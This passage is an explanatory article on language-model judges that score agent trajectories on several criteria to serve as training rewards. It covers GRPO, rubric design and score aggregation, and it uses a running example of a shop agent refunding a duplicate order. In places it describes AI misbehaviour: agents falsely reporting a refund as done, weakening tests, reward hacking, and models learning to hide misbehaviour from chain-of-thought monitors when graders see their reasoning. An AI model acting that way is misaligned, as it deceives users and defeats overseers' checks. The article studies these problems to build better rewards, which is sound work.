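# Language-model judges as multi-criteria reward signals for agent trajectories

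## Agents, judges and rewards: the background

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools and reading what they return, until it finishes or gives up. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. For some tasks, a short program can calculate the reward. For many others, developers use a second language model, the judge, which reads the record of an attempt and scores it on one or more criteria, such as whether the agent completed the task and whether it reported truthfully on what it had done. These scores serve as the reward. The agent learns whatever behaviour earns high scores, so it can learn bad behaviour if the judge mistakenly scores it highly.

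### Trajectories and single answers

A trajectory is the record of an agent's attempt at a task. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence of actions (tool calls and messages to the user) interleaved with observations (tool results and the user's replies) that ends in a final answer. Many agents also write out their reasoning between actions. A full record includes that reasoning and the final state of the database, files or web pages the agent worked with.

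Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. A customer clicked twice and now has two identical orders; she wants the duplicate cancelled and her money back. The agent can look up orders, cancel them, issue refunds and write to her. One trajectory might run: her message, a line of reasoning, a look-up, the two orders in the result, a cancellation, its confirmation, a refund request, the payment system's reply, a closing message. The shop wants a score on four criteria:

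- success: the agent cancelled the duplicate and refunded its price;
- absence of side effects: the agent changed nothing else, and the order she meant to keep will still ship;
- honesty of the final report: the closing message matches what happened;
- courtesy: the agent treated her politely throughout.

An attempt can easily do well on some of these and badly on others. The refund request may return an error while the agent's closing message promises the money within three days. That agent was polite and damaged nothing, but it failed at the task and misreported the result. Another agent may cancel and refund both orders and accurately tell her so.

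A grader can see all of a single answer, such as a reply to a medical question, at once. In a trajectory, the evidence for different criteria may be far apart, and the error message that shows that the agent's closing statement is false may be one line among thousands. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives trajectory lengths of 50 to 200 steps. In its formal model, the agent sees screenshots or page text but not the hidden state of databases, files and the network. A judge with only the transcript has the same partial view. Much of the controlled evidence on judges comes from single answers, and these differences limit how far it applies to trajectories.

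### From reward to training update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far in the episode. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. In the standard setting that Hu and colleagues describe, the reward is 1 when the task is completed and 0 at every earlier step, so it doesn't indicate which of the dozens of steps contributed to success.

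Policy-gradient methods, which most of these agents use, can handle this crudely. They make every action in a better-than-expected trajectory more probable and every action in a worse-than-expected one less probable. This relies on many attempts, over which an action that usually helps appears more often in the better trajectories. A trajectory's advantage is how much better it did than expected.

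Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the expected reward for a task from the policy's other attempts at it. Hu and colleagues call it the dominant method for training interface agents online, meaning on fresh attempts.

1. The policy attempts one task several times. It samples its words at random, so the attempts differ. The group sizes in *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open-source models, range from 8 attempts for instruction following to 128 for tool use.
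2. A judge, a program or a combination of the two gives each trajectory *i* a reward rᵢ.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward, m.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, s. The advantage is then Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.
5. It updates the policy. Every token (word or word fragment) that the policy wrote in a trajectory with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in one with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A limit on how far one update can move the policy keeps training stable. The next round starts with fresh attempts from the updated policy.

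Suppose four attempts at a task earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If a judge instead scores the four attempts 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84, the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.04 affect training as strongly as the gap between failure and success. This helps if the judge's fine distinctions are real, but does harm if they are noise.

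The training objectives in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), both from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, subtract the group mean but omit the division. Under that rule, the second group above would have advantages of 0.03 and −0.01, a twenty-fifth of those in the first group.

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. Moonshot therefore chose mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty for K2. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the compact model trained more stably and gained more from relatively easy tasks with short trajectories than from harder ones. Graded scores from a judge ease the problem somewhat, because attempts that all fail may still differ in honesty or the damage they did.

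Plain GRPO also gives every token of a trajectory the same advantage. If an agent botches a refund and then closes with a truthful message, training therefore makes the truthful message less likely too. Some developers vary the reward within a trajectory. Moonshot AI's research agent, *Kimi Researcher*, learned from a single outcome reward r, but step i of a correct T-step trajectory received r × γ^(T − i), with γ between 0 and 1, so early actions earned more when the whole run was short. The *Nanbeige4.2-3B* training used rubrics (written sets of criteria) for single turns, with criteria such as tool-call accuracy and how much information the turn added. The scores penalised recurrent errors at the turn where they occurred.

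### Filtering and preference pairs

Judge scores can shape a model without being used in a reinforcement-learning update. The simplest way is to generate many trajectories, have a judge score them, and fine-tune the model to imitate the good ones. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot did this for Kimi K2. Moonshot gathered more than 3,000 real tools, synthesised over 20,000 others, and generated thousands of agents with different tool sets. Each task came with a rubric that set out success criteria, expected patterns of tool use and checkpoints. Simulated users and a tool simulator played out the episodes, and only trajectories that a judge found to meet the criteria went into the fine-tuning data. For coding, where authenticity mattered more, Moonshot added real execution environments and test suites.

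Judge errors do fairly little harm in filtering, because a wrong verdict lets only one bad example into a large set. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new attempts against the same judge and can settle on behavior that the judge wrongly rewards. However, filtering discards the failures, so the model learns nothing from them.

Preference pairs let developers train on failed attempts instead of discarding them. A judge picks the better of two attempts at the same task, and the winner and loser form one training example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser and needs no fresh attempts during training. Hu and colleagues describe it as the dominant method for offline training of interface agents. Developers can also use the pairs to train a separate reward model.

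Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes two common ways to use a judge. In pointwise judging, the judge reads one response and returns a score. In pairwise judging, it reads two and picks the better one. Comparing two pointwise scores gives a pairwise verdict, but a single pairwise verdict can't be converted into a score. Pairwise judging is attractive because it needs no absolute standard, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with group size. If every attempt is compared with every other, a group of 8 needs 28 comparisons and a group of 128 needs 8,128, while pointwise judging needs only 8 and 128 readings. With agents, each comparison also puts two long records into one prompt.

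### Where executable checks fall short

Developers have good reason to use a program to check success when one can, because it applies the same rule every time and, as Wolfe notes, is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. In τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, the check compares the final state of the database with the correct one and returns pass or fail. WebShop, a simulated shopping site, gives a graded score for how well the purchased product matches the requested attributes and price.

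Such checks exist for few tasks, because someone has to build the environment and specify a correct outcome for each task. Quinn and colleagues point out that testing on live systems may also do damage. Nobody should issue a refund or alter a customer's record just to find out whether an agent can. On web tasks, hand-written rules also reject many runs that human raters accept.

Even a sound check covers only what it inspects. A check of the shop's database cannot assess the agent's closing message, because the database ends up in the same state whether the message was true or false, polite or curt. Comparing the whole database catches a second cancelled order, but returns the same "fail" as for a refund that never went through. It also misses harm that does not change the records, such as the agent opening another customer's file. Hu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as easier to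 audit than preference labels, but do not assume they are complete or impossible to game.

### What a multi-criteria judge returns

For the trajectory with the failed refund and the false promise, an executable check returns 0. A judge that gives one overall mark out of ten might return a 6, and nobody could tell whether courtesy had made up for the lie. A scalar reward model, a neural network trained on human choices between pairs of outputs, also returns one number, and its criteria are only implicit in those choices. A multi-criteria judge returns four numbers, which, if it works properly, are low for success and honesty and high for the other two criteria.

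The case for separate criteria rests partly on the weaknesses of trained reward models, which need large volumes of comparisons and can end up rewarding response length, formatting quirks or the habits of particular annotators. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls them brittle and costly for these reasons. It proposes a checklist of separate subgoals for each question, as a middle ground between a right-or-wrong signal and a ranking. Liu, Xu and colleagues, who built a collection of prompts with matching rubrics, object that scalar and pairwise judgments fail to capture the many aspects of human preference. Separate criteria are also easier to change, because developers can rewrite a line of the rubric instead of collecting new preference data for a trained reward model.

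Both works make this case for single answers. The argument is at least as plausible for trajectories, which can go wrong in more ways, but trajectories are also harder to judge. Four scores improve on one only if the judge can keep the criteria separate. GRPO also takes a single reward per trajectory, so some rule still has to combine the scores.

### Developers' own accounts

Rubric rewards have spread from scoring answers to scoring agents within about a year. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* is typical of the work on answers. It used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, against a judge that had access to supporting documents the policy did not. The rubrics came from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics. It also improved on four reasoning benchmarks from outside that corpus,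 which is more independent evidence than the rubric score.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) used judges in several ways. For general prompts, K2 acted as its own critic, ranking its responses by comparing them in pairs. The rubrics covered clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone free of flattery, and human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular contexts. To curb reward hacking (high reward without the behaviour the developers wanted), two rules prohibited opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good. During training, Moonshot kept updating the critic on tasks with verifiable outcomes so that its more subjective judgments would stay tied to checkable ones. Moonshot applied this reward to answers and used a rubric judge to filter K2's agent trajectories.

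Two other parts of K2's training come closer to the honesty criterion in the refund case. Moonshot trained a judge to detect sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the context, and used it as a reward model. For instruction following, it added a check for responses in which the model falsely claims to have met an instruction. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* also acknowledges that the critic's rubrics penalise hedges and disclaimers, so the model may overstate its certainty. Such rubrics discourage an agent from admitting, as it should, that it does not know whether a refund went through.

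In February 2026 Moonshot extended the approach to agents. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes judges that score coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts, in addition to verified rewards where those exist. Moonshot says it uses graded judgments because they capture preferences that are hard to write into rules, and it uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking. The report's examples of what the judges assess are helpfulness, readiness of response, relevance, level of detail, the look of the artifacts and strict instruction following, but not side effects or honest reporting.

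A judge used to train an agent does not always read the agent's trajectory. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to research a question and write up the findings, and its judge scores only the final answer, from 0 to 4 on each criterion. A judge that saw only the shop's closing message could assess its courtesy but could not tell whether the refund had gone through.

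## How a judge scores a trajectory on several criteria

A judge's scores depend heavily on choices that developers make before it reads any trajectory. They choose the criteria, a scale for each, and which parts of the record the judge gets. They also decide whether the judge scores all the criteria in one reading, and whether it scores every step or only the whole episode.

### One list for every task

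The simplest option is to use the same list of criteria in every scenario. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does this in a simulated social world where two agents play characters with private goals. For example, one might want to sell an antique chair for $90 to a buyer who hopes to pay $80. The agents speak, gesture or act for up to 20 turns, and the judge then scores each agent on seven criteria. The last two columns of the table below show how closely GPT-4's scores followed human ratings in 2023, for characters played by a model and by a person.

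| Criterion | Range | What it measures | Correlation, model playing | Correlation, person playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term economic gains or losses | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
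| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of social norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent kept its secrets | 0.22 | not given |

Every range is ten points wide, but the meaning of zero varies by row. Zero is the worst score for goal completion, the best for secrets, and means no change for relationships. Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and obeying rules as a baseline, so an agent can only lose points on them. The shop's "absence of side effects" would fit the same kind of scale, since an agent shouldn't earn extra credit for leaving other customers' orders alone.

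Crowd workers scored 200 episodes on the seven criteria and wrote down their reasons. Zhou and colleagues averaged the workers' scores and correlated them with GPT-4's (1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated). GPT-4's scores matched the workers' fairly well on goals and badly on secrets. The correlations for secrets and social rules may be low partly because the scores varied little. GPT-4 gave the models average scores between −0.14 and −0.07 on both criteria, so a handful of episodes could determine the correlation.

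The direction of the errors is more worrying, because GPT-4 was more likely to give the higher mark where it and the workers disagreed. It often did so on secrets and social rules, where a high mark means that no breach occurred. The human scores were an imperfect standard too, since the workers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The model dates from June 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current judges perform. They do show that an overall agreement figure can hide large differences between criteria, since this judge's agreement with the workers ranged from 0.22 to 0.71 across criteria on the same episodes.

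### Lists written for the task

A fixed list of criteria leaves out whatever is specific to a task. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write the criteria from a description of the task. For tasks that chain calls to several web services, Ding suggests criteria such as selecting the right service, using correct parameters and recovering from errors. For software repair, the model wrote five criteria: issue understanding, repository navigation, code correctness, test coverage and patch minimality. The system writes one list per type of task and stores it for reuse, so every refund request at the shop would be scored on the same criteria.

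Five domain experts rated lists of criteria for 60 tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. The generated lists scored 4.3 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness, compared with 4.6 and 4.5 for lists written by experts. A generic list of helpfulness, safety and fluency scored 2.1 and 1.6. The generated lists sometimes missed specialised criteria that experts included, such as how an agent handles rate limits.

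Other developers write a new list for every single task. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, the tasks are real software issues, and a strong model explores the code repository before it writes the rubric. Each item has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have) and belongs to one of four groups:

- file change: the edits are small, local and sufficient;
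- specification alignment: the patch does what the issue describes;
- integrity: the agent did not weaken tests or make sweeping unrelated changes;
- runtime: the code should behave as intended when it runs.

A judge then marks each item *i* as met (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = 0), and the patch's score is S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, the weight of the items it met divided by the total weight. A patch that meets two items of weight 3 and one of weight 1 but misses one of weight 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

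Exploring the repository makes the items more specific, so a judge can check them with far less guesswork. Given only the issue text, the model wrote that a patch should target the code that handles relational operators. After looking through the files, it named the method to add and the class to add it to.

To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had a smaller model attempt each of 500 issues 16 times, used the rubric scores to pick one patch per issue, and checked that patch with hidden tests. With patches from Qwen3-Coder, the rubric picks were correct for 54.2% of issues, compared with 39.6% for random picks and 50.2% for picks by a judge that gave each patch a single score for correctness. With patches from the weaker Qwen3-32B, the rubric picks were correct for 40.6% of issues and the single-score picks for 37.1%.

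Much of this lead seems to come from the extra information in the rubric rather than from the separate criteria. The rubric writer had access to the repository, and the single-score judge did not. When the rubric writer lost that access, results fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B. The rubric was then 2.6 points ahead of the single-score judge for Qwen3-Coder and half a point behind for Qwen3-32B.

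Tailored lists can also be too narrow, because the model that writes them tends to base them on one solution. The human developers' patches for these issues all pass the tests, yet they averaged only 0.82 on the rubrics from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main rubric writer. They lost marks mostly on where and how widely they edited. Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric failures in that group as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause, and the other 46% as faults in the rubrics, such as over-specification. Because a model made this classification, it is weaker evidence than a human review.

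Scores from different rubrics are not comparable, since 0.8 on an easy rubric may indicate a worse trajectory than 0.6 on a hard one. GRPO avoids most of this problem if all attempts at a task are scored with the same rubric, because it compares those attempts only with each other.

### Yes or no, or a graded scale

Raghavendra and colleagues use yes-or-no items, while SOTOPIA and Ding's system use graded scales. A bare number from 1 to 5 leaves the judge to decide what a 3 means, so Ding's system describes every level in words. Level 1 stands for "broken", 3 for "acceptable" and 5 for "exemplary", each with concrete examples of behaviour. For the honesty of the shop agent's closing message, the descriptions might run:

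- 1: the message promises money although the refund failed;
- 3: everything in the message is true, but it leaves out the failed refund;
- 5: the message reports the failure and explains what the customer can do.

The same distinctions can be written as yes-or-no items, such as "the message contains no false statement about the refund" and "the message mentions that the refund failed". No single item gives partial credit, but a rubric with twenty of them can still produce many different totals. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, partly correct work did get partial credit. Scores for patches that failed the hidden tests varied widely, often falling around 0.4 to 0.5, while scores for correct patches clustered between 0.85 and 1.0.

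Narrow yes-or-no items also make a judge more repeatable. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 items from Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics five times each, and the verdict changed on 2% of them, compared with 9% for items by the weaker Qwen3-32B. A repeatable judge can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake five times. But repeatability matters for GRPO, which can magnify random differences between attempts.

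Graded scales are better suited to qualities that come in degrees. For example, a message can be slightly cold or openly rude, and a list of banned phrases would capture that difference poorly.

### One call or many

A judge can score all the criteria in one call or score each in a separate call. With separate calls, the judge doesn't see its verdict on one criterion when it scores the next, but it has to process the trajectory again each time, which takes more compute. A later section covers how joint scoring affects the scores.

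In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of grading on 24 investment-banking tasks. The agents produced spreadsheets, slides and documents, and experts had written a median of 104 yes-or-no criteria per task. One existing judge, AutoRubric, sends the full trajectory again for each criterion. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, each call took about 357,000 input tokens. Grading a single task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the run.

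The judge Gandalf grades criteria in batches. Its developers varied the batch size and compared its verdicts with those of human bankers, using an F1 score for unmet criteria. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria that the judge caught with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
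| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Accuracy hardly changes across the table, while cost rises sevenfold. Dücker and colleagues used about 51 criteria per session for their main comparisons, which was slightly less accurate but much cheaper. The saving matters even more in training, where the judge must grade new attempts in every round. The study did not test one criterion per session, and its criteria are mostly narrow checks of facts and figures. Accuracy may fall more for broad criteria, such as courtesy and honesty, when they share a session.

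### Scoring each step: AdaRubric in full

SOTOPIA's judge scores an episode once, at the end, while Ding's system scores every step on every criterion. Ding's system also handles the full process of turning a task description into training data.

The system starts by prompting a language model for criteria that do not overlap, five by default, with weights that add up to 1. A program checks that the weights are right, that all five levels have descriptions and that the names of the criteria differ enough in meaning. If the list fails, the system prompts the model once more, then falls back on a template after a second failure. The overlap check compares only the names, so it might reject "task success" and "goal fulfilment" but pass two differently named criteria that measure the same thing.

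The judge then gets one step at a time, consisting of the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. For step k and criterion j it returns a score sₖⱼ from 1 to 5 and a confidence cₖⱼ from 0 to 1. "Confidence" here means how relevant the step is to the criterion. Looking up an order has little to do with courtesy, so its confidence for courtesy should be close to zero. By default, the system combines the step scores into a score for the criterion like this:

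s̄ⱼ = Σₖ wₖ cₖⱼ sₖⱼ / Σₖ wₖ

The step weight wₖ grows towards the end of the episode, and at the default setting the last step counts about 1.65 times as much as the first. The trajectory's overall score S is the weighted average of its criterion scores.

The formula as printed is flawed because it multiplies each score by its confidence but doesn't divide by the total confidence. A criterion that matters at only a few steps therefore gets a low score however well the agent did there. For example, in a five-step refund attempt with an honest closing message, honesty might get a 5 with confidence 1 at the last step and a 3 with confidence 0.1 at each of the other four. Ignoring the extra weight for later steps, the formula gives (4 × 0.1 × 3 + 5) / 5 = 1.24, close to the bottom of the scale. In an appendix, Ding justifies the method with a version that does divide by the total confidence,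 which gives 6.2 / 1.4 = 4.43. The appendix's version is the better one to reuse.

This average could be replaced by a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any step is poor, or by the minimum, which is the score of the worst step. Ding recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks. The minimum would suit side effects at the shop, where nine harmless steps don't make up for cancelling a stranger's order.

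Scoring each step shows where an agent went wrong, but a judge that gets only one step at a time can miss problems that span several, such as a closing message that contradicts an earlier error. It also takes many calls, because each criterion needs its own call at every step. With five criteria, a typical run of eight steps on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, needs 40 calls, and a run of 100 steps would need 500.

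A weighted average can hide a serious failure on one criterion. In Ding's example, a trajectory scores 5 for search, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. If reasoning has a weight of 0.3, the overall score is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which passes an overall threshold of 3.5. Ding's "DimensionAwareFilter" instead sets a minimum for every criterion. With a minimum of 3 for reasoning, it rejects this trajectory.

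Ding's proof that no overall threshold can replace separate minimums is flawed. It assumes that high scores on other criteria can always make up for a low one, but scores are capped at 5. In this example, a trajectory with a 1 for reasoning can never exceed 3.8 overall, so a threshold of 4 would exclude it. That threshold would also exclude a trajectory with 3.9 on every criterion, however, so separate minimums are still useful in practice.

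The system builds each DPO preference pair from two trajectories that pass the filter and have overall scores at least 0.5 apart. A trajectory in which a polite, efficient agent lied about the refund would therefore not appear even as the rejected example, and the policy would never get a pair that teaches it not to lie. Developers who especially care about one criterion may want to apply the minimum only to the preferred trajectory.

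Three annotators rated 300 pairs of trajectories from each of three benchmarks. With the filter, the scores correlated with human rankings at 0.79 on WebArena, 0.74 on ToolBench (calls to web services) and 0.77 on AgentBench (coding, operating-system and database tasks). Scores from GPT-4 without a rubric correlated at 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62.

The tailored criteria explain only part of AdaRubric's improvement on WebArena. A baseline with a fixed rubric and the same number of calls reached 0.68, and AdaRubric without its filter reached 0.74, so the fairest estimate of the gain from the criteria is about 0.06. Adding the filter raises the result to 0.79. The filter removes trajectories but doesn't improve the judge's scores for those that remain, so part of that rise could come from dropping difficult cases.

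Ding then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the pairs and compared the result with that of training on pairs from Prometheus, an earlier model built for judging.

| Benchmark | Before training | Prometheus pairs | AdaRubric pairs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.3% | 21.0% | 27.8% | 6.8 |
| ToolBench | 18.4% | 29.3% | 37.8% | 8.5 |
| AgentBench | 15.2% | 26.4% | 34.1% | 7.7 |

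These are rates of task success or completion, so they are stronger evidence than the judge's own scores would be. In a smaller experiment, Ding used the scores directly as the reward in online reinforcement learning and reported 30.2% success on WebArena, 6.6 points more than with Prometheus as the reward. All of these figures are Ding's own. The benchmarks measure only whether the agent finished the task, so the figures don't show whether the trained agents became more honest or caused fewer side effects.

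### What the judge is shown

The evidence a judge needs may be in the agent's actions, its files or the state of the system it worked on. Dücker and colleagues compared four judges that work from different material, using banking and personal-assistant tasks. Earlier collections of human verdicts, such as AgentRewardBench, had covered web agents. Two bankers marked each of the 2,464 banking criteria as met or unmet, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Another 396 criteria came from the personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and booking events.

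| Judge | What it works from | Errors on banking tasks | Errors on assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The recorded trajectory, without the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, which it opens in a planned sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | The agent's own environment, with read-only access to files and tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |

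The trajectory alone was surprisingly good evidence. It records each tool call and its result, which is most of what a judge needs to tell whether an agent sent a message. Archipelago's extracted text often lacks that information, and its error rate doubled on the assistant tasks. On the banking tasks, AutoRubric's error rate was highest for visual presentation, at 17.0%, because no single tool call shows how a finished slide looks. Gandalf could open the slides, but its error rate was only slightly lower, at 16.1%.

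Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf themselves. The table doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the four judges differ in more than the material they get. When Dücker and colleagues removed Gandalf's access to the environment's data tools but let it keep the files, F1 changed by less than 0.01. They suspect the agents had already copied the relevant data into their files. They did not train any agents with these verdicts.

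A judge needs screenshots to score some criteria, but they aren't enough for others. For example, a screenshot of a spreadsheet shows a total but not whether a formula calculated it or the agent typed it in. Ding applied AdaRubric to agents that work from screenshots, and the rubric writer added criteria such as how well the agent interpreted the image. The scores' correlations with human ratings were 0.76 and 0.73 on two benchmarks, close to those for text.

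Developers disagree most about whether the judge should see the agent's chain of thought. Ding's judge reads it at every step. Raghavendra and colleagues give their judge only the issue, the rubric and the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence a judge's verdict.

OpenAI has a different reason for withholding the chain of thought from graders. Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and if reasoning that looks bad lowers the reward, a model may learn to hide those signs while still misbehaving. On September 28, 2026, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for the safety documentation that it believes developers should need before they continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training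 AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has not always managed to follow this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's own account of training runs on recent models in which graders did have access to the chain of thought.

Even without the agent's reasoning, the shop's judge can detect that the agent's promise is false by comparing it with the payment system's error message. It can't determine whether the agent misread the error or lied, but it doesn't need to, because the shop's criterion requires only that the closing message match what happened.

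### Criteria that are hard to score

The shop's other criteria are less well written. Success, for example, combines two demands, a cancellation and a refund. If the agent cancels the duplicate but the refund fails, a yes-or-no judge must answer "no", just as it would for an agent that did nothing. On a graded scale, one judge might give half marks and another almost none. SOTOPIA's believability criterion also combines two demands, natural behaviour and consistency with the character, and an agent can chat naturally while acting out of character.

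Splitting a criterion usually helps, but it can change what the reward favours. With four equally weighted criteria, success makes up a quarter of the total. If success is split into two criteria, each with the same weight as the others, it makes up two-fifths. Some demands are also only worth meeting together. An agent that refunds the duplicate without cancelling it has given away goods, and splitting the criterion would give it half credit for doing so. It's better then to keep one criterion and state in the rubric that both parts are necessary.

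The side-effects criterion requires that the order the customer meant to keep "will still ship", which the judge can't check because shipping happens after the episode ends. A judge that has to answer yes or no will guess, perhaps from the agent's own assurance. The shop could instead ask whether the order is still active at the end of the episode, with the same items and address. This is a slightly different requirement, but it can be checked against the database.

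Where no such substitute exists, the judge needs a "cannot tell" option, and developers must decide how to score it. If they leave the criterion out of the average, an agent can benefit from not producing evidence. If they count it as unmet, they penalise good agents for gaps in the record. I expect counting it as unmet to be safer when the agent could have produced the evidence, for instance by looking up the order once more before finishing.

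Criteria can also conflict. Suppose the shop's software can only cancel both orders together. The agent could cancel both and reorder the one the customer wants, which would then arrive a week late, or it could leave both orders in place and tell the customer it can't help. It would lose marks for side effects with the first choice and for success with the second, so even an accurate judge would give neither trajectory full marks. Zhou and colleagues point out a similar tension in SOTOPIA, where revealing a secret can improve a relationship by building trust.

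More careful scoring won't resolve such a conflict, because the developers haven't decided what they want. They can settle some cases in the rubric, for instance by requiring the agent to ask the customer before making a change that affects her other order. Otherwise the weights determine which of the two agents gets the higher reward, even if nobody considered this case when choosing them.

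## Turning several scores into one training signal

The aggregation is the rule that combines a judge's scores into a single reward. Even with the same judge and the same scores, the choice of rule can determine whether training makes a behaviour more or less common.

### Weighted sums and checklists

Most developers use a weighted sum. If rⱼ is the trajectory's score on criterion j and wⱼ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

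R = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ

For yes-or-no items, dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, as in Raghavendra and colleagues' score for patches. This needs a small change when the checklist also contains faults with negative weights, such as "the agent promised money that was not on its way". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards for single answers, gives the standard formula:

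R = clip( Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ⁺ wᵢ )

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that item i applies and 0 if it doesn't. Σ⁺ is the sum of the positive weights only, so an answer scores 1 if every positively weighted item applies and no negatively weighted item does. "Clip" changes a negative result to 0.

Clipping negative scores to 0 can erase a penalty. Suppose success has a weight of 3, courtesy 1 and a false promise −2, and the total is divided by the sum of the positive weights. An agent that fails politely but makes a false promise gets (1 − 2) / 4 = −0.25, which is clipped to 0. An agent that fails, curtly admits it and makes no false promise also gets 0, so the policy learns nothing about false promises from this pair.

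*Rubrics as Rewards* phrases criteria about faults positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and gives them positive weights. If "the agent made no false promise" has a weight of 2, the agent that lied gets 1/6 and the honest agent gets 2/6. The drawback is that an agent that does nothing also gets 2/6.

Some developers replace each yes-or-no verdict with the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", which should allow partial credit. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), however, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 when the judge is confident, so the result is nearly the same as with plain verdicts.

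### Four attempts at the refund

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the duplicate-order task from the shop. The judge scores success, honesty and absence of side effects as 0 or 1 each, and courtesy from 0 to 10.

- A cancels the duplicate, refunds it and truthfully reports this, but is curt.
- B does the same more politely, but also cancels the order the customer wanted to keep, and says so.
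- C can't get the refund through and very politely promises the money anyway.
- D can't get the refund through either, and admits it.

| | Success | No side effects | Honesty | Courtesy | Sum | Advantage | Sum with courtesy from 0 to 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | −1 | 3.4 | +1.36 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 | +1 | 2.9 | +0.39 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | +1 | 2.0 | −1.36 |
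| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | −1 | 2.5 | −0.39 |

The plain sum punishes A, the only clean success, and rewards both the agent that cancelled the wrong order and the agent that lied. This unintended result occurs because courtesy has a range ten times as wide as each of the other criteria, so five points of courtesy outweigh success, harmlessness and honesty combined.

Putting courtesy on a scale from 0 to 1 fixes most of the problem. A now has the highest advantage and C the lowest. But B's advantage is still positive, so training makes everything B did more likely, including cancelling the wrong order.

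### Leaving the weighing to the judge

Developers can avoid choosing weights by letting the judge weigh the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* compares the two approaches on single answers. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program calculates the weighted sum. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10.

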